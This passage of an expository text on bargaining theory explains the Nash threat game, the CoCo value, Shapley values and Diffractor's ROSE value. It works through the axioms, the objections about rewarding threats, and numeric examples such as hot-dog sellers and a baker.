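2. Each person receives what the Nash solution gives them from that point.

People choose their threats with the second stage in mind, so a good threat improves the final agreement for the person making it, even if it would be unpleasant to carry out. The agreement always lies on the Pareto frontier, so a change of threat that helps one person hurts the other. Nash proved that this contest has an equilibrium and that all its equilibria lead to the same final payoffs, so the model avoids the earlier difficulty of different equilibria leading to different agreements.

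The weak point of Nash's model is that people must commit themselves to their threats, even though carrying out a threat after talks have failed may only hurt the person who made it. Abreu and Pearce study a setting where this commitment matters less. Two people keep interacting while they negotiate, they can sign binding contracts, and there is a very small chance that either is a stubborn type who follows a fixed strategy. A person can then secure almost the payoff that Nash's model predicts by imitating a stubborn type who demands that payoff and carries out Nash's threat until the other gives in. In *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats*, Abreu and Pearce (2015) later developed a suggestion of Nash's into another argument for the same solution. These results make the model more believable as a prediction of what hard bargainers will do, but a group can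 accept the prediction and still want a different rule for itself.

### The CoCo value

Nash's model becomes much simpler when utility is transferable. Suppose the threats would leave Alice with t_A and Bob with t_B, and the largest total they can reach together is s. They divide the gain equally, as before, so Alice gets

½s + ½(t_A − t_B)

and Bob gets ½s − ½(t_A − t_B). As Kohlberg and Neyman (2021), in *Cooperative strategic games*, explain, only the difference between the two threat payoffs matters. Alice tries to make t_A − t_B as large as possible, and Bob tries to make it as small as possible. By a theorem of von Neumann's, there is a number δ such that Alice can guarantee a difference of at least δ and Bob can prevent anything higher. The result is

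Alice: ½s + ½δ

Bob: ½s − ½δ

Kalai and Kalai (2011), in *Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited*, reach the same formula by splitting a game into two parts. If an outcome pays Alice a and Bob b, then

a = (a + b)/2 + (a − b)/2

b = (a + b)/2 + (b − a)/2

The first terms are the same for both people, so in that part of the game they want the same thing. The second terms are exact opposites, so that part is pure conflict. The solution, called the CoCo value (short for cooperative–competitive), adds the best result of the cooperative part to the result of the competitive part.

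In Kalai and Kalai's example, Alice and Bob each choose whether to sell hot dogs at the airport, which has 80 customers, or the beach, which has 200. Alice earns $3 per customer and Bob earns $1. If they choose the same place, they share its customers equally.

| | Bob at the airport | Bob at the beach |
|---|---|---|
| Alice at the airport | (120, 40) | (240, 200) |
| Alice at the beach | (600, 80) | (300, 100) |

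Without an agreement, Alice and Bob both go to the beach, where she earns $300 and he earns $100. The largest total is $680, with Alice at the beach and Bob at the airport. In the competitive part, each does best by going to the beach, which puts Alice $200 ahead. The CoCo value splits the $680 equally and then moves half of Alice's lead from Bob to her, which gives Alice 340 + 100 = $440 and Bob 340 − 100 = $240. To reach this split, Alice earns $600 at the beach and pays Bob $160 to stay away.

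The sellers would carry out both threats here anyway, but the formula doesn't require this. In an example from Kohlberg and Neyman, Alice chooses "up" or "down". If she chooses "down", both she and Bob get nothing, and if she chooses "up", Bob picks between (1, 5) and (2, 4). If each follows self-interest, they end up at (1, 5). The CoCo value is (3, 3), because Alice can threaten to choose "down" and reduce the difference between them to zero. If she could lose 1 unit by carrying out this threat, her share falls to 2.5, so a threat is worth less when carrying it out hurts the person who made it.

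### Larger groups and Shapley values

Shapley proposed a way to divide what a group earns. If the members join one at a time, each raises the value of the coalition they join by some amount. A member's share, called the Shapley value, is the average of this amount over all possible orders of joining.

To use it, we need to know what each coalition is worth. Harsanyi treated the coalition and everyone outside it as two players in Nash's threat game. With transferable utility, a coalition is then worth its CoCo value against the rest. Kohlberg and Neyman apply the method to an official who can license only one of several projects and might take bribes. Suppose Alice and Bob each have a project worth 1.

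- **The official against Alice and Bob:** the official can refuse both licences, so each side gets 1/2.
- **The official and Alice against Bob:** the pair can license Alice's project and leave Bob with nothing, so they get 1. The same is true of the official and Bob against Alice.

| | Adds if first | Adds if second | Adds if third | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
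| Alice | 0 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/6 |
| Bob | 0 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/6 |

With nine applicants instead of two, the official would get 9/10. The applicants compete for one licence, so the official's threat to refuse any one of them is very strong.

Kohlberg and Neyman also give a shortcut. Let δ(S) be the largest lead in total payoff that coalition S can guarantee over everyone else. In a group of n members, member i gets

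(1/n) × (δᵢ,₁ + δᵢ,₂ + … + δᵢ,ₙ)

where δᵢ,ₖ is the average of δ(S) over all coalitions of k members that include i. For the official, this is (0 + 1 + 1)/3 = 2/3. Kohlberg and Neyman prove that the formula follows from four conditions resembling Shapley's own and a fifth condition about threats: if no coalition can guarantee a lead over the rest, and the largest total for the whole group is also zero, everyone gets zero. The formula never leaves anyone below their maximin payoff.

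For groups that can't make payments, Harsanyi used the weights at a point on the Pareto frontier as exchange rates and looked for a point that matches the resulting payoffs. When the disagreement point is fixed, this gives the Nash solution. *A coco theory for cooperative bargaining* (2025) finds another link to the Nash solution by splitting bargaining solutions into parts, as Kalai and Kalai split games. The Nash solution is the only scale-invariant one that satisfies the axiom based on this split.

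### Why the CoCo value rewards threats

In *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)*, Diffractor (2022) objects that the CoCo value encourages everyone to invent worse and worse ways to hurt other people. If Bob finds a free way to do something that Alice would pay $1,000 to avoid, he can demand $500 for not doing it.

To see this in a small game, suppose Bob chooses one of three options and Alice can only pay him.

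| Bob's option | Alice | Bob | Total | Bob's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Second | 6 | 2 | 8 | −4 |
| Third | −10 | 3 | −7 | 13 |

The largest total is 8, and Bob's best threat is the third option, which puts him 13 ahead of Alice. The CoCo value therefore gives him 4 + 6.5 = 10.5 and Alice 4 − 6.5 = −2.5. To reach these values, Bob takes the second option and Alice pays him 8.5. If the third option didn't exist, his best threat would be the first option, and the CoCo value would give him 6 and Alice 2. Being able to threaten the third option therefore gains him 4.5, although he would never take it for its own sake.

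One reader of Diffractor's posts doubts that this is a real problem. The reader argues that threats seem ugly because people feel empathy, which their utility functions should already include, and because morality reflects existing agreements that nobody wants to dissolve and renegotiate. This may explain why ordinary negotiations are less brutal than the theory suggests, but the CoCo value still gives members of a group an incentive to spend effort on weapons that none of them will use.

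To avoid rewarding threats, we have to drop one of the conditions behind the CoCo value. Kalai and Kalai (2011), in *Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited*, prove that when both people know all the payoffs, it is the only rule for two people that satisfies these five:

- **Pareto optimality:** the total is as large as possible.
- **Shift invariance:** if Alice gets an extra $100 in every case, she ends up $100 better off and Bob's payoff doesn't change.
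- **Payoff dominance:** someone who gets more than the other person in every case ends up with at least as much.
- **Redundancy:** a new option that only reproduces a mixture of old ones makes no difference.
- **Monotonicity in actions:** gaining an option never makes a person worse off.

Diffractor rejects the last one. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. A driver whose car has no steering wheel can't swerve, so any sensible opponent will. If someone installs a steering wheel, the opponent can demand that this driver swerve some of the time, so the new option makes the driver worse off.

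Monotonicity also explains how the proof leads to rewarding threats. If the third option were the only thing Bob could do by himself, Alice would gladly concede a lot to get him to agree to something else. Monotonicity then implies that giving him his other options can't reduce his share. But Alice might make concessions to prevent a harm that Bob can't avoid causing, yet refuse them when he could choose something better for himself.

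### Falling back on self-interest

A natural fix is to use a disagreement point where everyone pursues their own interests. In the small game, Bob would choose the first option for himself, so the disagreement point is (0, 4). Dividing the gain equally gives Alice 2 and Bob 6, whether or not the third option exists.

When both people can act, Diffractor suggests using a correlated equilibrium, in which a shared random signal recommends an action to each person and neither can gain by ignoring the recommendation. These equilibria are easier to compute than Nash equilibria, but most games have many of them, so the two people still have to agree on one. In a larger group, a coalition's worth is also unclear because it depends on whether the outsiders work together. Kosoy claims that the recursive disagreement point in the previous section likewise gives members no reason to make threats.

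If the disagreement point is based on self-interest, a small change in one agent's preferences can move it a long way. Suppose Bob comes to value the third option at 4.01 instead of 3. He now prefers it to the first option, so the disagreement point moves to (−10, 4.01) and his share rises from 6 to about 11. Bob would therefore gain from learning to enjoy hurting Alice just enough to make the third option his favourite. Demski notes that people have a reason to change their preferences in this way before they bargain.

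Demski also doubts that threats are as irrational as this repair assumes. If Bob can choose his whole policy in advance, including what he will do when talks fail, his best policy may be to commit to the third option, because Alice will then give in and he will never have to carry it out. Demski suggests that the disagreement point should reflect what actually happens when bargaining breaks down, but nobody observes the conflicts that an agreement prevents.

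### The ROSE value when only Bob can act

Diffractor's own proposal is the ROSE value, which stands for "random-order surplus extraction". When Bob acts and Alice can only pay him, the rule is simple. Bob gets the most he could get for himself without being paid, and Alice gets the rest of the largest total:

Bob: max u_B

Alice: max (u_A + u_B) − max u_B

In the small game, Bob could get 4 from the first option. Alice pays him 2 to take the second option instead, so both end up with 4. In practice, she might add a cent to give him a reason to accept.

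| Rule | Alice and Bob with the third option | Alice and Bob without it |
|---|---|---|
| CoCo | −2.5 and 10.5 | 2 and 6 |
| Equal gains over Bob's own favourite | 2 and 6 | 2 and 6 |
| ROSE | 4 and 4 | 4 and 4 |

If Bob comes to value the third option at 4.01, ROSE raises his share only to 4.01.

Diffractor proves that for games of this kind, ROSE is the only rule that satisfies five axioms:

- **Maximin:** both people get at least their maximin payoffs.
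- **Redundancy:** adding a copy of an existing option changes nothing.
- **Pareto optimality:** they reach the largest total.
- **Monotonicity for Bob:** gaining options never makes Bob worse off.
- **Threat resistance:** if Bob gains the power to destroy any amount of either person's utility, up to some limit and at no other cost, along with whatever else he does, the result stays the same.

The fourth axiom is weaker than the condition that Diffractor rejected. It applies only when Alice has no actions except payment, so there is no game of Chicken to win by having fewer options. It still excludes the rule that equally divides the gain over Bob's own favourite option. If Bob has only the first two options, that rule gives him 6. If he gains an option worth 5 to Alice and 4.01 to him, he would choose it without payment, leaving no gain to divide, so he would get 4.01 and regret having the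 option.

The proof takes four steps. We can follow them in the small game, where the ROSE value is (4, 4).

1. **Start with a simpler game.** Bob can press a button that gives both people 4, or he can take any original option that gives Alice at least 4, which here means only the second. He can guarantee himself 4 by pressing the button. Alice gets at least 4 whatever he does, as long as she refuses to pay. The total can't exceed 8, so by the maximin axiom each gets exactly 4.

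2. **Give Bob the power to destroy.** He can now reduce either person's utility along with any choice he makes. By threat resistance, both still get 4.

3. **Add the missing options.** Bob could already produce the first option's payoffs, (0, 4), by pressing the button and destroying 4 of Alice's utility. He could produce the third option's payoffs, (−10, 3), by destroying 14 of Alice's utility and 1 of his own. Both options are redundant, so adding them changes nothing. This works in general because no option can give Bob more than his maximum.

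4. **Remove the additions.** Take away the button and the power to destroy, which leaves the original game. Bob has lost options, so by monotonicity he gets at most 4. The first option still guarantees him 4, so he gets exactly that. By Pareto optimality, Alice gets the other 4.

### When both people can act

For general games with two people, Diffractor imagines tossing a coin to decide who has the initiative. Suppose Alice wins the toss. She commits herself to a strategy and then pays Bob just enough to respond in the way that is best for their total, instead of the way that is best for him. The most she can extract is

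E_A = max over Alice's strategies of (the largest total that Bob's response can produce − the most Bob can get for himself)

Bob then offers her something better. If both carry out the plan with the largest total overall, T, he will make sure that she still gets E_A, and he will keep the rest. If Bob wins the toss, he gets E_B and Alice keeps the rest. The average of the two cases is

Alice: ½T + ½(E_A − E_B)

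Bob: ½T − ½(E_A − E_B)

This has the same form as the CoCo value, but it depends on how much each agent can extract by paying the other, not on how far each can get ahead. A strategy may involve chance, and the agent who responds knows the odds but not the result of the draw.

An agent no longer gains from unconditional destruction. If Alice acquires a machine that destroys $1,000 of Bob's money whatever he does, using it lowers the total and Bob's best payoff by the same amount, so the difference between them doesn't change.

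The hot-dog example shows how much the two rules can differ even when nobody makes an unusual threat. If Alice has the initiative, she goes to the beach. Bob could earn $100 there or $80 at the airport, so she pays him $20 to go to the airport and keeps $580. If Bob has the initiative, he goes to the beach. Alice could earn $300 there or $240 at the airport, so he pays her $60 to go to the airport and keeps $140. She then offers to swap places, which earns more in total, and keeps $540 while he still gets $140. On average, Alice gets $560 and Bob gets $120, compared with $440 and $240 under the CoCo value.

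Bob's competition costs Alice $300, but under ROSE he receives little for giving it up because the beach is worth only $20 more to him than the airport. This seems right if Bob would go to the beach out of spite, but harsh if he just wants to sell there. The rule treats both cases the same because it is based on how much he would lose by leaving, regardless of his reasons.

Diffractor connects the formula to a method for refusing unfair offers from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and decision theory. Suppose Bob thinks an equal division of $100 is fair, but Alice insists on keeping $60. If Bob always accepts, Alice has a reason to insist, and if he always refuses, both get nothing over a small disagreement. He can accept with a probability just below 5/6. Alice then expects slightly less than $50, so she gains nothing by insisting, while Bob still expects about $33. Two people reach the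 ROSE value if each limits the other in this way, using a self-serving idea of fairness, and they then share the gain from avoiding the conflict.

### Three or more members

With more members, we could again treat each coalition as one player and take Shapley values, this time using ROSE to decide what each coalition is worth. Diffractor found that this can give someone less than their maximin payoff. One of the players in the original example is a bomb, but the same problem can arise among three people. Suppose Carol can make a repair that costs her $1 and is worth $10 each to Alice and Bob. She can guarantee herself 0 by doing nothing.

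Alice alone is worth $10, because Bob and Carol, acting as a team, would make the repair for Bob's sake and Alice would get it free. If Carol joins Alice, their team has to bear the $1 cost and Bob gets the repair free, so Carol lowers the coalition's value by $1, to $9. If she joins first or last, she adds nothing. Her average contribution is −$0.33, and with ten people benefiting instead of two it would be about −$0.82. Carol will therefore refuse, and nobody will get the repair.

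Diffractor's repair no longer treats everyone outside a coalition as one team. The agents take a random order of initiative, and earlier agents must compensate each later one separately. The last agent would do whatever suits them best, so the one before compensates them just enough to do something else, and so on back to the first. The agents then agree on the best plan for everyone, and each keeps what their cooperation adds after those earlier in the order have received what they could extract. The final value is the average over all orders.

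| Rule | Alice | Bob | Carol |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoCo with Shapley values | $6.33 | $6.33 | $6.33 |
| ROSE with Shapley values | $9.67 | $9.67 | −$0.33 |
| ROSE after the repair | $9.50 | $9.50 | $0 |

Diffractor proves that the repaired rule gives everyone at least their maximin payoff. The rule also never gives anyone more than the most they could get in the game without payments. Carol could get at most 0 in that game, so the others reimburse her $1 and she gains nothing from a repair worth $20. Under the CoCo value, they would pay her $7.33.

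### Bargaining without side payments

ROSE extends to groups without money in the same way as the CoCo value, with weights on the frontier as exchange rates. When two people have to agree on an outcome, let b_A and b_B be the most that Alice and Bob could each get without leaving the other below the disagreement point. An outcome qualifies if some positive weights fit it and also satisfy

w_A(b_A − u_A) = w_B(b_B − u_B)

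The rule therefore compares what people give up, as Nalebuff did, instead of what they gain. The disagreement point matters only because it limits how much each person could demand.

ROSE gives each person 50 cents of the dollar whether Bob's fallback is 0 or −$20, because the most that either could demand is the whole dollar in both cases. Having a better fallback still helps. When Alice and Bob divide 100 units and get nothing without an agreement, raising Alice's fallback to 20 gives her 60 units under both ROSE and the Nash solution. Lowering Bob's fallback to −20 instead would also give her 60 units under the Nash solution, but it has no effect under ROSE.

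The protection does not stop Alice from lowering Bob's share by destroying his alternative. If that alternative is worth 20 units, Alice can demand at most 80 and Bob gets 60. If she can destroy it, his share falls to 50.

Ray and Vohra (2024) give threats by coalitions a similarly limited role. Their solution maximizes a product of gains over the disagreement point. What a coalition could do by itself constrains the agreement but isn't subtracted from its members' payoffs.

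Unlike the Nash solution, ROSE can select more than one outcome. Suppose Alice and Bob can reach (10, 0), (9, 5), (5, 9), (0, 10) and lotteries over them, and both get 0 without an agreement. Each could demand at most 10. Three outcomes qualify:

| Outcome | Alice gives up | Bob gives up | Weights that equalize the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| (9, 5) | 1 | 5 | 5 and 1 |
| (7, 7) | 3 | 3 | 1 and 1 |
| (5, 9) | 5 | 1 | 1 and 5 |

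Alice will argue for the first and Bob for the last. Diffractor suggests that they bargain again over which of these to choose, repeating if necessary, so that each round concerns a smaller amount. How to set the disagreement point in the later rounds is still unclear. Diffractor also hasn't proved that a ROSE outcome exists in every game without side payments.

### Threats that still work

Threat resistance covers only harm that falls on Bob whatever he does, so Alice can still gain from conditional threats. Suppose Bob can choose (0, 4) or (6, 2), with Alice's utility listed first, and Alice can set a trap that lowers his utility by 3 only if he makes the first choice. If she has the initiative, the trap lowers the most Bob can get for himself from 4 to 2, so she can extract 6 instead of 4. If he has the initiative, nothing changes. The ROSE value changes from 4 each to 5 for Alice and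 3 for Bob.

A trap that harmed Bob by 1,000 would gain Alice no more than this, because extra harm makes no difference once the first choice is worse for him than the second. Diffractor considers this a large improvement on the CoCo value, under which the reward for unconditional harm grows with the harm. But if both people could attach penalties to everything except giving in, the result would approach a coin toss over who gets their own way. Diffractor has since described another candidate that avoids this problem, though it needs more work.

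### Bread that Bob has already baked

A reader of Diffractor's work raised a different objection. Bob is a baker who has already made a loaf of bread, which he can give to Alice or throw away. He has no use for it, so the most he can get without payment is 0. Under ROSE, Alice pays him a cent, even if the bread is worth $5 to her.

The reader suggests that Bob could phone Alice before he bakes. If the ingredients cost $1, she has to promise him at least that much, so she pays $1.01. If there is only a 50% chance that she will want the bread, she can promise $1.01 whether or not she wants it, or $2.02 only if she does. Bob then covers his costs but still makes almost no profit. Under the CoCo value, they would share the $4 gain equally, and Alice would pay $3.

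The example also shows why it is hard to reward the baker without rewarding threats. Suppose the bread already belongs to Alice, and Bob is a vandal who can destroy it without losing anything. She has $5 worth of bread if he leaves it alone and nothing if he doesn't, and he gets 0 either way. These payoffs are the same as in the baker's case, so in both cases Bob gets $2.50 under the CoCo value and almost nothing under ROSE. A rule that depends only on the payoffs has to treat the baker and the vandal alike, so the group has to settle who owns the bread before it applies the rule.
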